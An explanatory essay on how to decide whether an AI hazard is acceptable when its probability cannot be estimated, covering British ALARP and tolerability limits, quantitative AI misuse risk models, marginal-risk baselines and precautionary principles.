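# Deciding whether an AI hazard is acceptable when its probability cannot be estimated

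## How hazards are normally accepted: registers, tolerability limits and ALARP

Hazard acceptance is the step in safety management at which an organisation decides whether to go ahead with an activity that could hurt people. Engineers who run chemical plants or certify airliners have a fairly settled procedure. They list what could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, reject any risk above a fixed limit, and reduce the rest until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Companies that build and release AI models now face similar decisions. But nearly every step of the procedure needs a probability, and nobody has a defensible estimate for some of the harms that worry these companies most, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic.

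*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) splits risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Planning comes first because that is when an organisation sets its acceptance criterion, the rule it will later use to judge whether a hazard is acceptable. If it chose the rule after seeing the results, it would tend to choose one that fits them.

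### Hazard, risk and the register

A hazard is a possible source of harm, while risk also includes how likely that harm is. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase. The water is a hazard because someone could slip on it, and the risk is the chance of that happening together with some measure of the injury. Ziosi and colleagues point out that international standards define risk in different ways. The general standard for risk management defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the guide for safety standards defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under the safety definition, the risk from a hazard cannot be stated without a probability.

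People have some freedom in what they call the hazard. For a store of flammable liquid, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) prefers to treat the storage as the hazard, although one could say that the true hazard is the liquid's chemistry. HSE prefers this because it suggests practical measures, such as storing less, storing something safer or storing it better. Similarly, describing an AI hazard as "anyone can use a model that plans network intrusions" suggests restricting who can use the model, while "the model is very capable" suggests no action.

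HSE expects employers to deal only with hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, though the harm need not have happened before. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, tells its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* that the mere possibility of harm brings a risk within the legal duty if someone could reasonably have foreseen it.

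A control is anything that makes the harm less likely or less severe, and residual risk is what remains once the controls are working. The risk register, which many engineers call a hazard log, is the maintained record of all this. Layouts differ, but most registers have fields like those below, filled in for an invented site that takes deliveries of ammonia, a toxic gas.

| Field | What it records | Invented entry |
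|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The possible source of harm | Unloading ammonia from road tankers |
| Cause | How the harm could begin | A hose coupling fails |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | Death of workers in the unloading bay |
| Likelihood | How often the cause occurs | Once in 100 years |
| Controls | Measures already in place | Shut-off valve; monthly inspection |
| Residual risk | What remains with those controls working | 1 in 10,000 a year for each worker |
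| Owner | The person who answers for the entry | Site operations manager |
| Status | Open, accepted or closed, with a review date | Open: decision due on a second valve |

Many organisations replace the figures with scores from one to five and multiply severity by likelihood. A likelihood score of 2 still stands for a band of probabilities, so whoever assigns it is claiming to know which band the hazard falls in. ONR also expects a written assessment to take account of uncertainty, but the usual register has no field for it.

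### Three regions and their limits

The acceptance criterion most British engineers learn began with a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and in 1988 HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. It set three tests: whether the risk is so great, or the outcome so unacceptable, that it must be refused altogether; whether the risk is so small that no further precaution is necessary; and, if it lies between the two, whether it has been reduced to the lowest practicable level.

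HSE later extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry and named the regions unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. In HSE's usage, a tolerable risk is one that people live with for the sake of some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it where they can.

Numerical tolerability limits separate the regions. The limits in the table are chances of death, except in the last two rows, which give the chance of the event itself. The nuclear figures come from ONR's 2014 assessment principles.

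| What the limit applies to | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| A worker in any industry (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| A member of the public exposed to an industrial risk (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| A person outside a nuclear site, from accidents (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| A nuclear accident that kills 100 people or more (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
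| A system failure that destroys an airliner | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | No separate limit |

For comparison, HSE put the yearly risk of death at work for high-risk groups in industries such as mining at about 1 in 1,000, and the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about 1 in 1 million.

European certification guidance for large aeroplanes derives the aviation figure from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million flight hours. The guidance then assumes that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number it describes as arbitrary. Dividing the allowance among them gives each failure a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

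So the limits are useful conventions, and regulators do change them. In its *Consultation Document* (2026), ONR proposed raising from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts the yearly radiation dose to people off-site below which it would not normally spend effort. It also proposed to stop calling such figures targets. The law does not require anyone to make a risk "tolerable". ONR explains in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that tolerability is a policy for directing its own attention, while the duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies in all three regions. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry often loses sight of this.

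HSE proposed numerical criteria only for very limited categories of risk, chiefly those involving deaths. The criteria do not cover harms such as a loss of privacy or a corrupted election. AI companies have mostly written their own criteria as capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and rarely as yearly chances of death.

### Gross disproportion, with a worked example

Between the limits, risks must be reduced until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The meaning of this phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal had to decide how much the mine's owner should have done to prevent it. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion"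 between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

The test therefore favours safety. An employer must adopt a measure even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

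The ammonia site shows how the arithmetic runs when a case is less obvious. P marks each place where a probability enters.

Suppose the coupling fails once in 100 years (P1). The shut-off valve fails to close one time in 20 (P2), so an uncontrolled release happens about once in 2,000 years. In such a release, each worker on the payroll has a 1 in 5 chance of being in the bay and dying (P3). Multiplying the three figures gives each worker a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. That is ten times below the upper limit for workers and a hundred times above the lower one, so the site may operate, provided the risk is ALARP.

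What more could the site do? It could fit a second valve, at a cost of £150,000. When the first valve fails, the second would fail too one time in 10 (P4), so it would remove nine-tenths of the risk. Ten workers share that risk, which makes 0.001 expected deaths a year, or 0.02 over the 20 years the plant has left. The second valve would avert 0.018 of those. At £2 million for each death averted, the benefit comes to £36,000, leaving discounting aside. (The £2 million is invented, but HSE's own figure in 2008 was about £1.65 million.)

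The valve costs a little over four times what it is worth, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the site can reject it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and no court has set a ratio for that. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, mentions a suggested ceiling of 10, with the permitted ratio rising as the initial risk rises. ONR also starts from 10 for high risks. If the ammonia site has settled on 5 for a risk of this size, it must buy the valve. P1, P2 and P3 determine both the benefit and the ratio against which the site judges the cost.

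Suppose P1 is wrong by a factor of ten. If the coupling fails once in 1,000 years, the valve costs about 42 times its benefit and the site can decline it. If it fails once in 10 years, each worker's risk is 1 in 1,000, which is the limit above which the whole operation would be refused. P4 could be wrong for a different reason, since a hard frost might jam both valves at once. Engineers can keep such errors small for couplings and valves because thousands are in service and their failures are recorded. A developer about to release the first model with some new ability has no such record.

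British regulators do not insist on this arithmetic. ONR calls the test primarily a qualitative one and reduces it to asking what more you could do and why you shouldn't do it. Usually nobody calculates anything, because they can follow established good practice, the controls that a regulator already recognises as sufficient in similar circumstances. But ONR also warns that good practice is less helpful in novel or unusual situations, and for a new technology HSE tells people to return to first principles and compare the risk with the sacrifice. Experienced people can often make that comparison by judgement, but someone who judges that a measure "would hardly reduce the risk" has still estimated a likelihood, without writing it down.

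### Whether the 2001 framework is still current

*Reducing risks, protecting people* is still the standard reference for this approach, though it is about 25 years old. HSE has moved it to the National Archives. In a notice dated June 2025, HSE says it is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and republishing the tolerability framework as web pages, with "no intent to change the principles", so the three regions remain HSE policy.

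Gross disproportion is less settled. The Supreme Court's 2011 judgment in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a case about hearing loss among factory workers, includes a remark that the test is "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. The law firm Burges Salmon connects that remark with a November 2025 proposal by a government taskforce on nuclear regulation to replace gross disproportion with a plainer test of what is proportionate. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government instead undertook to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and to have an expert panel report by June on how that industry applies the tolerability framework. It left the framework itself unchanged. ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings in late July. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow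 walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

### Four states of knowledge

The procedure works for the ammonia site because the people running it know what can happen and roughly how often. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), reserved the word "risk" for that condition and used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the chances. In his example of risk, a steady, known proportion of champagne bottles burst in the cellar, so the producer treats the breakages as a cost of business and doesn't worry about any one bottle.

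Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher, widened the scheme in *Keep it complex* (2010) by asking how firm our knowledge is of the likelihoods and of the outcomes, which gives four states.

Stirling uses the term "risk" for cases where both the possible outcomes and their probabilities are well understood. A customer-service chatbot that sometimes quotes the wrong refund policy is an example. Its operator can count the errors in a sample of logged conversations and knows what each one costs, so an ordinary risk register works well for this hazard.

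Under uncertainty, the outcome is clear enough but its likelihood is not. The standard AI case is a model that gives a novice the missing steps for making a dangerous pathogen. We can describe the resulting epidemic, but we have no track record for how often a novice would try, how often the model's help would make the difference, or how often the attempt would then succeed. These quantities would take the places of P1, P2 and P3 in the ammonia calculation. One can write numbers there anyway, and some people think one should, but they would not be the same kind of number as a failure rate for couplings.

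Ambiguity is the reverse case, in which people know fairly well what will happen but disagree about what it amounts to. Some users of companion chatbots will come to rely on them emotionally, and a company can measure how many do. But people disagree about whether that reliance is an injury, a comfort or simply the product working as intended. This is a dispute about values, so the company cannot fill in the severity field by collecting more data.

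Ignorance is the state in which some possible outcomes have not been identified. For example, engineers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants partly because they were neither toxic nor flammable. No one had thought to assess whether they would damage the ozone layer. For AI, it is only possible to suggest where such surprises might arise, for instance when very large numbers of AI agents bargain and trade with each other on behalf of different owners.

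HSE draws part of this distinction by separating uncertainty, where people have identified the factors that matter but cannot say precisely how likely or how large the effects are, from ignorance, where they are unaware of the factors. It has a separate, precautionary rule for hazards that it cannot assess in the usual way. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to security matters such as sabotage and theft, because an intelligent adversary plans around the defences. It looks instead at the threat, the target's attractiveness and vulnerability, and the possible consequences. Much AI misuse also involves an adversary who adapts. The register can include such hazards, with their likelihood marked as unknown, but not hazards that nobody has thought of.

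## When the probability is missing, and the case for estimating it anyway

It was possible to decide about the ammonia site's valve because someone could supply four probabilities and a price for each death averted. For some AI hazards, all of those inputs are in doubt, each for different reasons, and more data would resolve only some of the doubts.

### Which inputs fail

The accident record contains very little about the gravest AI harms, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), so assessors use modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. The absence of incidents can still be informative. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk of such attacks, but that bound does not include any risk the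 new model adds.

An engineer with no failure data for a new valve can still reason from its drawings, but a language model has no equivalent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers fit billions of parameters to data, so they have no first-principles account of how the system works. The path from the model to the harm is also disputed. Biologists, for example, disagree about how far laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to write down, and therefore about whether written advice would remove the main obstacle. No single party holds all the relevant facts, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to attack.

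Earthquake specialists split risk into the hazard, the people and property exposed to it, and how vulnerable those are. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, apply this scheme to general-purpose AI and find all three parts hard to estimate, because people can use it for tasks it was never trained for. For example, it is easy to foresee that someone will trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but until the model is in wide use, it is hard to estimate how often this will happen.

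*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic difficulty. A probability distribution divides a total of one among the possible outcomes, so somebody must first be able to describe those outcomes. The paper compares AI with a new drug. Doctors may not know how often the drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. With frontier AI, there are some harms that nobody has yet imagined.

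AI systems also change after the assessment. A site installs the same valve it tested, but what a model can do depends on what people attach to it. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may test a model with less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will have. Other firms may also retrain it for their own purposes.

Finally, applying ALARP requires putting a monetary value on the harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that AI with certain abilities could cause 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, and values the damage at about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million a death. This would meet the $100 billion threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At the £2 million a death used for the ammonia site, the same deaths come to £24 billion, well below that threshold.

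Deaths are also easier to price than other harms, because most regulators have some figure for them. Benefits are hard to price too. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation, using company revenue as a proxy for benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because much of its value, such as scientific advances, may never appear in anyone's revenue.

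### The case for stating a number anyway

Risk modellers accept most of this but still want the calculation done. Their central argument is that deciding whether to release a model involves a judgement about the probability of harm, even if the company doesn't write it down. Suppose a model is worth £1 billion to society and misuse could cost £1 trillion (both figures are invented). A company that releases it, and that cares about the balance of good and harm, is acting as though the chance of such misuse is below 1 in 1,000. It shouldn't release the model if it believes the chance is higher, and if it believes the chance is lower, it can say so and let other people check. If it leaves the likelihood field blank, it still makes this judgement, but nobody else can correct it.

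Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this argument most forcefully in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its warnings about superhuman AI. They reviewed the safety frameworks of five AI companies as of early 2025 and found that none provided for estimating any probabilities. They argue that the frameworks treat any danger they leave out as small, though nobody has shown that it is.

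Collman and colleagues use persuasion as their example. Anthropic's policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company thought the danger was not yet well enough understood. They argue that a well-supported claim that the risk of catastrophe from persuasion is below some percentage would justify leaving it out, but poor understanding would not. They want estimates for unknown dangers too, with wide ranges where knowledge is poor, and they cite NASA as an organisation that publishes its chances of catastrophic failure. They also expect honest figures to show that companies should stop building larger models, so the demand for numbers doesn't come only from people who want releases approved.

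Numerical estimates also have practical advantages. If an assessor predicts that a model will increase cybercrime tenfold and losses stay flat, the estimate clearly needs revising, whereas no later event can show that a prediction of a "significant" increase was wrong. Two experts who disagree about a total can go through the calculation and find the step they disagree on. A company that never estimates risk can't say how much of it a safeguard removes. A lack of data doesn't rule out estimation, since the nuclear industry has long used expert judgement where failure records are insufficient.

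### How modellers build an estimate

Murray and colleagues set out a method in six steps, and a companion study applies it to computer crime: Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The modellers first choose scenarios that stand for a larger range of attacks, for instance a criminal gang that locks the files of small firms and demands a ransom. They then break each scenario into four factors:

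*yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

The third factor is itself a chain. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step in it does, so

*P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given the one before)*

Next they estimate a baseline for each factor, assuming attackers who use little or no AI, from past cases and reports about known criminal groups. They then choose indicators of what a model can do, in this study its scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks of hacking skill. Experts estimate what each factor would become if attackers had a model that could solve a given task from those benchmarks, each giving a best guess and a range. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. Each draw takes all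 its values from the same expert, so that one person's pessimism carries through the whole calculation.

The experts used a version of the Delphi method, in which people make estimates, discuss their differences and then estimate again. The modellers approached 43 specialists, but only nine took part, and they covered one scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the modellers prompted language models to play experts and had one human specialist look for implausible answers.

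### What the estimates show

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI as of October 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline, most of all for phishing. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable state attackers and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues offer two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average, so the fall is at least partly an artefact of the method.

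For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The two groups differed far more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'. One human expert, asked how much AI would raise a factor, gave a figure that was a third of the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

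Estimates for biology follow the same pattern. Righetti multiplies six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the number of people who would die. Eleven reviewers (six specialists and five forecasters with strong records) then supplied their own figures. Two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute asked larger groups about human-caused epidemics. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 forecasters, and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people.

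| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance at present | Yearly chance given stated AI abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers of Righetti | The same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, median specialist | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
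| Parry and colleagues, median respondent | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage, in 2028 | 0.3% (middle half of answers 0.005% to 1%) | 0.7% |

The four central figures are close together, but their agreement is less reassuring because the same institute was involved in all four. The spread is more informative. Among Parry and colleagues' respondents, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

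Nobody can check a forecast of an event this rare within a useful time, but Parry and colleagues could check one of the estimates that go into it. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. It randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and mid-2025 language models. Beforehand, the median respondent expected 27% of the second group to finish the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, against 6.6% of those without language models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%.

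After hearing the result, respondents lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of that agreement may come from imitation. Forecasters also don't always err towards alarm. Parry and colleagues mention that AI benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

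None of these exercises covers harms that nobody has listed. For those, Carpenter and colleagues propose pairing people who write detailed catastrophe scenarios with insurance underwriters who estimate their probabilities and losses. American insurers already do part of this. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Repeating the exercise would identify harms that nobody had imagined, so that people could at least argue about a figure for them. Carpenter and colleagues accept that some harms would always remain unimagined.

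### Why a limit should inform the decision and not settle it

Suppose a company does estimate the probability at 1% a year. It could decide by comparing this with a tolerability limit, as the ammonia site did. Such a limit lets a company hold cyberattacks and epidemics to the same standard. Koessler and colleagues, who call these limits "risk thresholds", think companies should set them but should not yet let them determine releases. They would use the limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and would base most decisions on those. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or run more tests.

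Their main reason is that the estimates are weak, but they also worry about incentives. If a product's release depends on a risk estimate, the company that produces the estimate has a strong incentive to make it low. When informed people differ by a factor of 200, the company can choose a low figure without claiming anything absurd. One remedy they suggest is to split the calculation among assessors who each estimate a single step, which makes it harder for any of them to bias the total.

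The modellers can fairly reply that a capability threshold is not a measure of risk, and that a company needs the same uncertain chain of estimates to put one in the right place. The approach of Koessler and colleagues helps mostly because the company makes the estimate before any particular release depends on it. The company is then less tempted to shade the figure, but it knows no more about the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) observes that for novel catastrophes an estimate may give a very broad plausible range and no clear line, and advises setting thresholds with a margin to allow for this.

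Even industries with far better data than AI combine probabilistic estimates with requirements that apply however unlikely the event is. Touzet and colleagues found this in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines.

### A test for leaving the numerical method

An assessor who could drop the numbers whenever they seemed shaky would soon drop them whenever they were inconvenient. A usable test should therefore begin by following the modellers' advice. For each hazard, the assessor takes these steps:

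1. Write out the calculation anyway. Give every input a low and a high value that some informed person will defend, and name the person or study.
2. Work out the decision across that range. If it comes out the same throughout, accept it, because greater precision would change nothing.
3. If the decision changes, find the inputs responsible. Ask whether any trial, test or record could narrow them enough before the decision is due, or whether the decision can wait for one.
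4. Leave the numerical method only if the answer is no. Record the range, the inputs responsible and the evidence that would reopen the calculation.

The assessment of the chatbot that misquotes refund policies ends at step 2. The ammonia site's ends at step 3, where failure records are enough to decide it. The pathogen hazard requires step 4. A trial like Active Site's can measure whether a model helps novices in the laboratory, but no trial can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic, and the result of Righetti's calculation depends on that number as much as on any other input.

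When applying the test, a company should not treat an unwelcome number as a reason to abandon the estimate. If the whole range lies above the tolerability limit, the company should refuse the activity. If the list of outcomes is incomplete, a refusal based on the known harms still stands, because harms that nobody has thought of can only add to the total, but an acceptance needs support from some other method.

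The argument about implied probabilities is still useful after step 4. Whatever method the company uses, the assessor can work out what someone would have to believe about the likelihood for the decision to make sense, then ask whether anyone is willing to defend that belief. This tests the decision but doesn't provide an estimate of the likelihood.

### Marginal risk

Some companies take a third approach and assess only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as other models already available. European transport regulation has a similar rule that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art.

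Marginal risk is appealing because an experiment can sometimes measure how much AI adds to a risk when nobody can estimate the total. Active Site compared novices who had language models with novices who didn't, and it didn't need to know the yearly chance of an epidemic. Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, as long as the company states the increase in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

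The same model can look dangerous against one baseline and harmless against another. Ziosi and colleagues list the baselines developers choose, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's own previous model and competitors' models.

A moving baseline is worse because it can hide a rising total. Suppose the yearly chance of a major outbreak is 0.3%, and every company accepts any model that adds no more than 0.05 percentage points to the risk from models already released. Ten releases can raise the chance to 0.8% even though every model passed. Ziosi and colleagues report that critics call this the "boiling frog" problem. Competition can speed it up. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline may also include models that companies expect their rivals to release, each company can justify acting recklessly by arguing that the others will too.

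Fixing the baseline at a past date would show the whole increase in risk, but it would make a release look worse than it is when rivals already offer the same dangerous help, because withholding the model may then prevent very little harm. It is therefore worth estimating both the marginal increase, to see what this release would change, and the increase since a fixed date, to see whether many small changes have together become intolerable.

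### Four ways to release a model

A hypothetical company has trained a model that is unusually good at laboratory biology and must decide how to release it. All the numbers that follow are invented. We will also use this case to try out the alternatives to the numerical method.

Under option A, the company publishes the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that anyone can run and alter it. Under B, it keeps the weights private and lets the public use the model through an interface it monitors. Under C, it does the same but only for vetted users, and under D, it does not release the model.

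Let *u* be the yearly harm from misuse if the model were open to everyone. Nobody knows how large *u* is. Each option lets through a planned share of that harm, called its leak. The safeguards may also work less well than planned, and *k* stands for how far they leak beyond the plan: at *k* = 1 they perform as designed, and at *k* = 2 they let through twice as much. Then

*yearly net result = benefit − k × leak × u*

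*k* applies only to options B and C, because A has no safeguards and D has nothing that needs them. The results below use *k* = 1.

| Option | Benefit | Leak | Net result if *u* = 10 | Net result if *u* = 100 | Net result if *u* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: publish the weights | 100 | 1 | 90 | 0 | −900 |
| B: monitored interface | 80 | 0.2 | 78 | 60 | −120 |
| C: vetted users only | 40 | 0.05 | 39.5 | 35 | −10 |
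| D: no release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For option B at *u* = 100, the sum is 80 − 1 × 0.2 × 100 = 60. Because D always scores zero, the results show each option's marginal value relative to a world without this model. The table also puts benefits and harms in the same units, which assumes that somebody has solved the pricing problem.

The best option is A if *u* is 10, B if it is 100 and D if it is 1,000. Applying ALARP also requires knowing *u*. Moving from A to B gives up 20 units of benefit and prevents 8, 80 or 800 units of harm, and whether that loss of benefit is grossly disproportionate depends on which figure is right.

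The company could put probabilities on the three columns and take an average. Suppose two assessors both give *u* = 100 a 9% chance. The first gives *u* = 1,000 a 0.1% chance, the second gives it 1%, and each puts the remaining probability on *u* = 10. On the first assessor's figures, A averages 80.9 and B 76.2, so the company should publish the weights. On the second's, A averages 72 and B 74.4, so it should keep them. The choice depends on whether a rare outcome has a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, a much smaller disagreement than the one among the outbreak forecasters. If no study can settle which is right before the release date, and the release can't wait for one, the company has reached step 4.

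## Precautionary tests: when plausible harm is enough to refuse

The company with the biology model still has to decide how to release it without a probability to rely on. One response is to ask whether the harm is serious and plausible enough to act on, rather than how likely it is. Rules that take this approach are collectively called the precautionary principle. The principle first appeared prominently in an international treaty in 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version to guide the regulation of pollutants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces much of the principle's appeal to cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late to prevent severe damage.

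### The parts of a precautionary rule

There are many versions of the precautionary principle, and some conflict. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in all of them. The harm condition describes the damage that matters, the knowledge condition sets how much evidence there must be that the activity could cause it, and the remedy is what someone must do once both conditions hold. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls these parts a "tripod" and treats all three as adjustable. Someone who appeals to the principle without specifying them has not yet proposed a rule that anyone could follow.

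| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causes and effects not established | Take precautionary measures |
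| A strict example from Steel | Irreversible harm | The harm is possible | Ban the activity |
| A milder example from Steel | Irreversible harm | Some scientific evidence | Use an alternative if feasible |

Under the strict example, the company could not release its model in any form, because nobody can show that irreversible harm is impossible. Under the milder one, it would look at the evidence and then consider whether it could give vetted users access instead of publishing the weights.

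### Weak and strong forms

The United Nations' Rio Declaration is the standard weak form of the precautionary principle. It rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company could take no precautions and still comply, as long as it didn't cite uncertainty as its reason.

Steel thinks the weak form has more force than that. He treats it as a constraint on decision procedures, under which nobody should adopt one that scientific uncertainty can prevent from reaching a decision. His reading of the Rio text rules out, for example, an AI company's policy of adding safeguards once someone shows that a risk exceeds its tolerability limit. For the pathogen hazard, nobody may ever be able to show this, so the company could follow its policy for ever without adding any safeguards.

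The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea, the developer must show safety to some agreed standard before going ahead, where previously its opponents had to show harm before anyone could stop it. This is more modest than proof of absolute safety, which critics sometimes take the statement to require and which nobody could provide. Shifting the burden also matters because a developer whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to look for harm. That is a particular worry with AI, since the developer controls access to an unreleased model.

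Some campaigners want a strong precautionary test for AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it. The statement is a few lines long and doesn't specify what evidence should produce the consensus, so a developer could not tell from it which tests to run.

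### How British regulators decide

HSE has a more detailed procedure. It invokes the precautionary principle when two conditions hold:

- There is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote. The reason can come from empirical evidence or from a plausible causal hypothesis.
- The uncertainty is so great that assessors cannot evaluate the suggested outcomes with enough confidence to continue the ordinary risk assessment.

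HSE then replaces the missing probabilities with credible scenarios. Assessors describe how the hazard could lead to harm and treat that description as true when they choose controls. In HSE's example, assessors who suspect that a chemical causes cancer assume that it does and control it very strictly. The scenario can range from a "most likely" worst case to the worst case possible, depending on the degree of uncertainty. HSE accepts that this assessment is narrower than the full method and works only if assessors choose the scenarios carefully.

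In one credible scenario for the biology model, a thief takes over a vetted customer's account and asks for help with a dangerous virus. The company would assume that the theft succeeds and ask which of its controls would still limit the harm. It would not try to estimate how often this scenario occurs.

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which examines the evidence behind proposed British regulations, has a guidance note on using the precautionary principle. RPC divides the decision into four stages:

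1. **Evidence of harm.** The government department should offer recorded cases of the harm if it can. Failing that, it can use evidence from a similar activity or product, and in a highly novel area it can rely on a strong theoretical argument.
2. **Irreversibility.** The department asks what could happen if it did nothing, including how severe the harm would be and how many people it would affect. If it claims that the harm is irreversible, it needs evidence, for instance that a return to the earlier state would be impossible or very expensive. It should also consider what the precaution would do to innovation, investment and competition.
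3. **Degree of uncertainty.** The department must show that nobody is likely to be able to assess the risk, or to assess it well enough before it is too late to intervene.
4. **Review.** The department monitors the results and reconsiders the decision as knowledge improves, possibly sooner than the five years that are usual for secondary legislation.

The third stage prevents weak evidence alone from justifying precaution. RPC warns that a careless reading of the general criteria could justify almost any intervention for which there is little evidence of a problem, so it expects every effort to reduce the uncertainty first. The biology company passes this stage because no trial can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic. It would fail if an eight-week laboratory study could supply the missing fact and the company had chosen not to run it.

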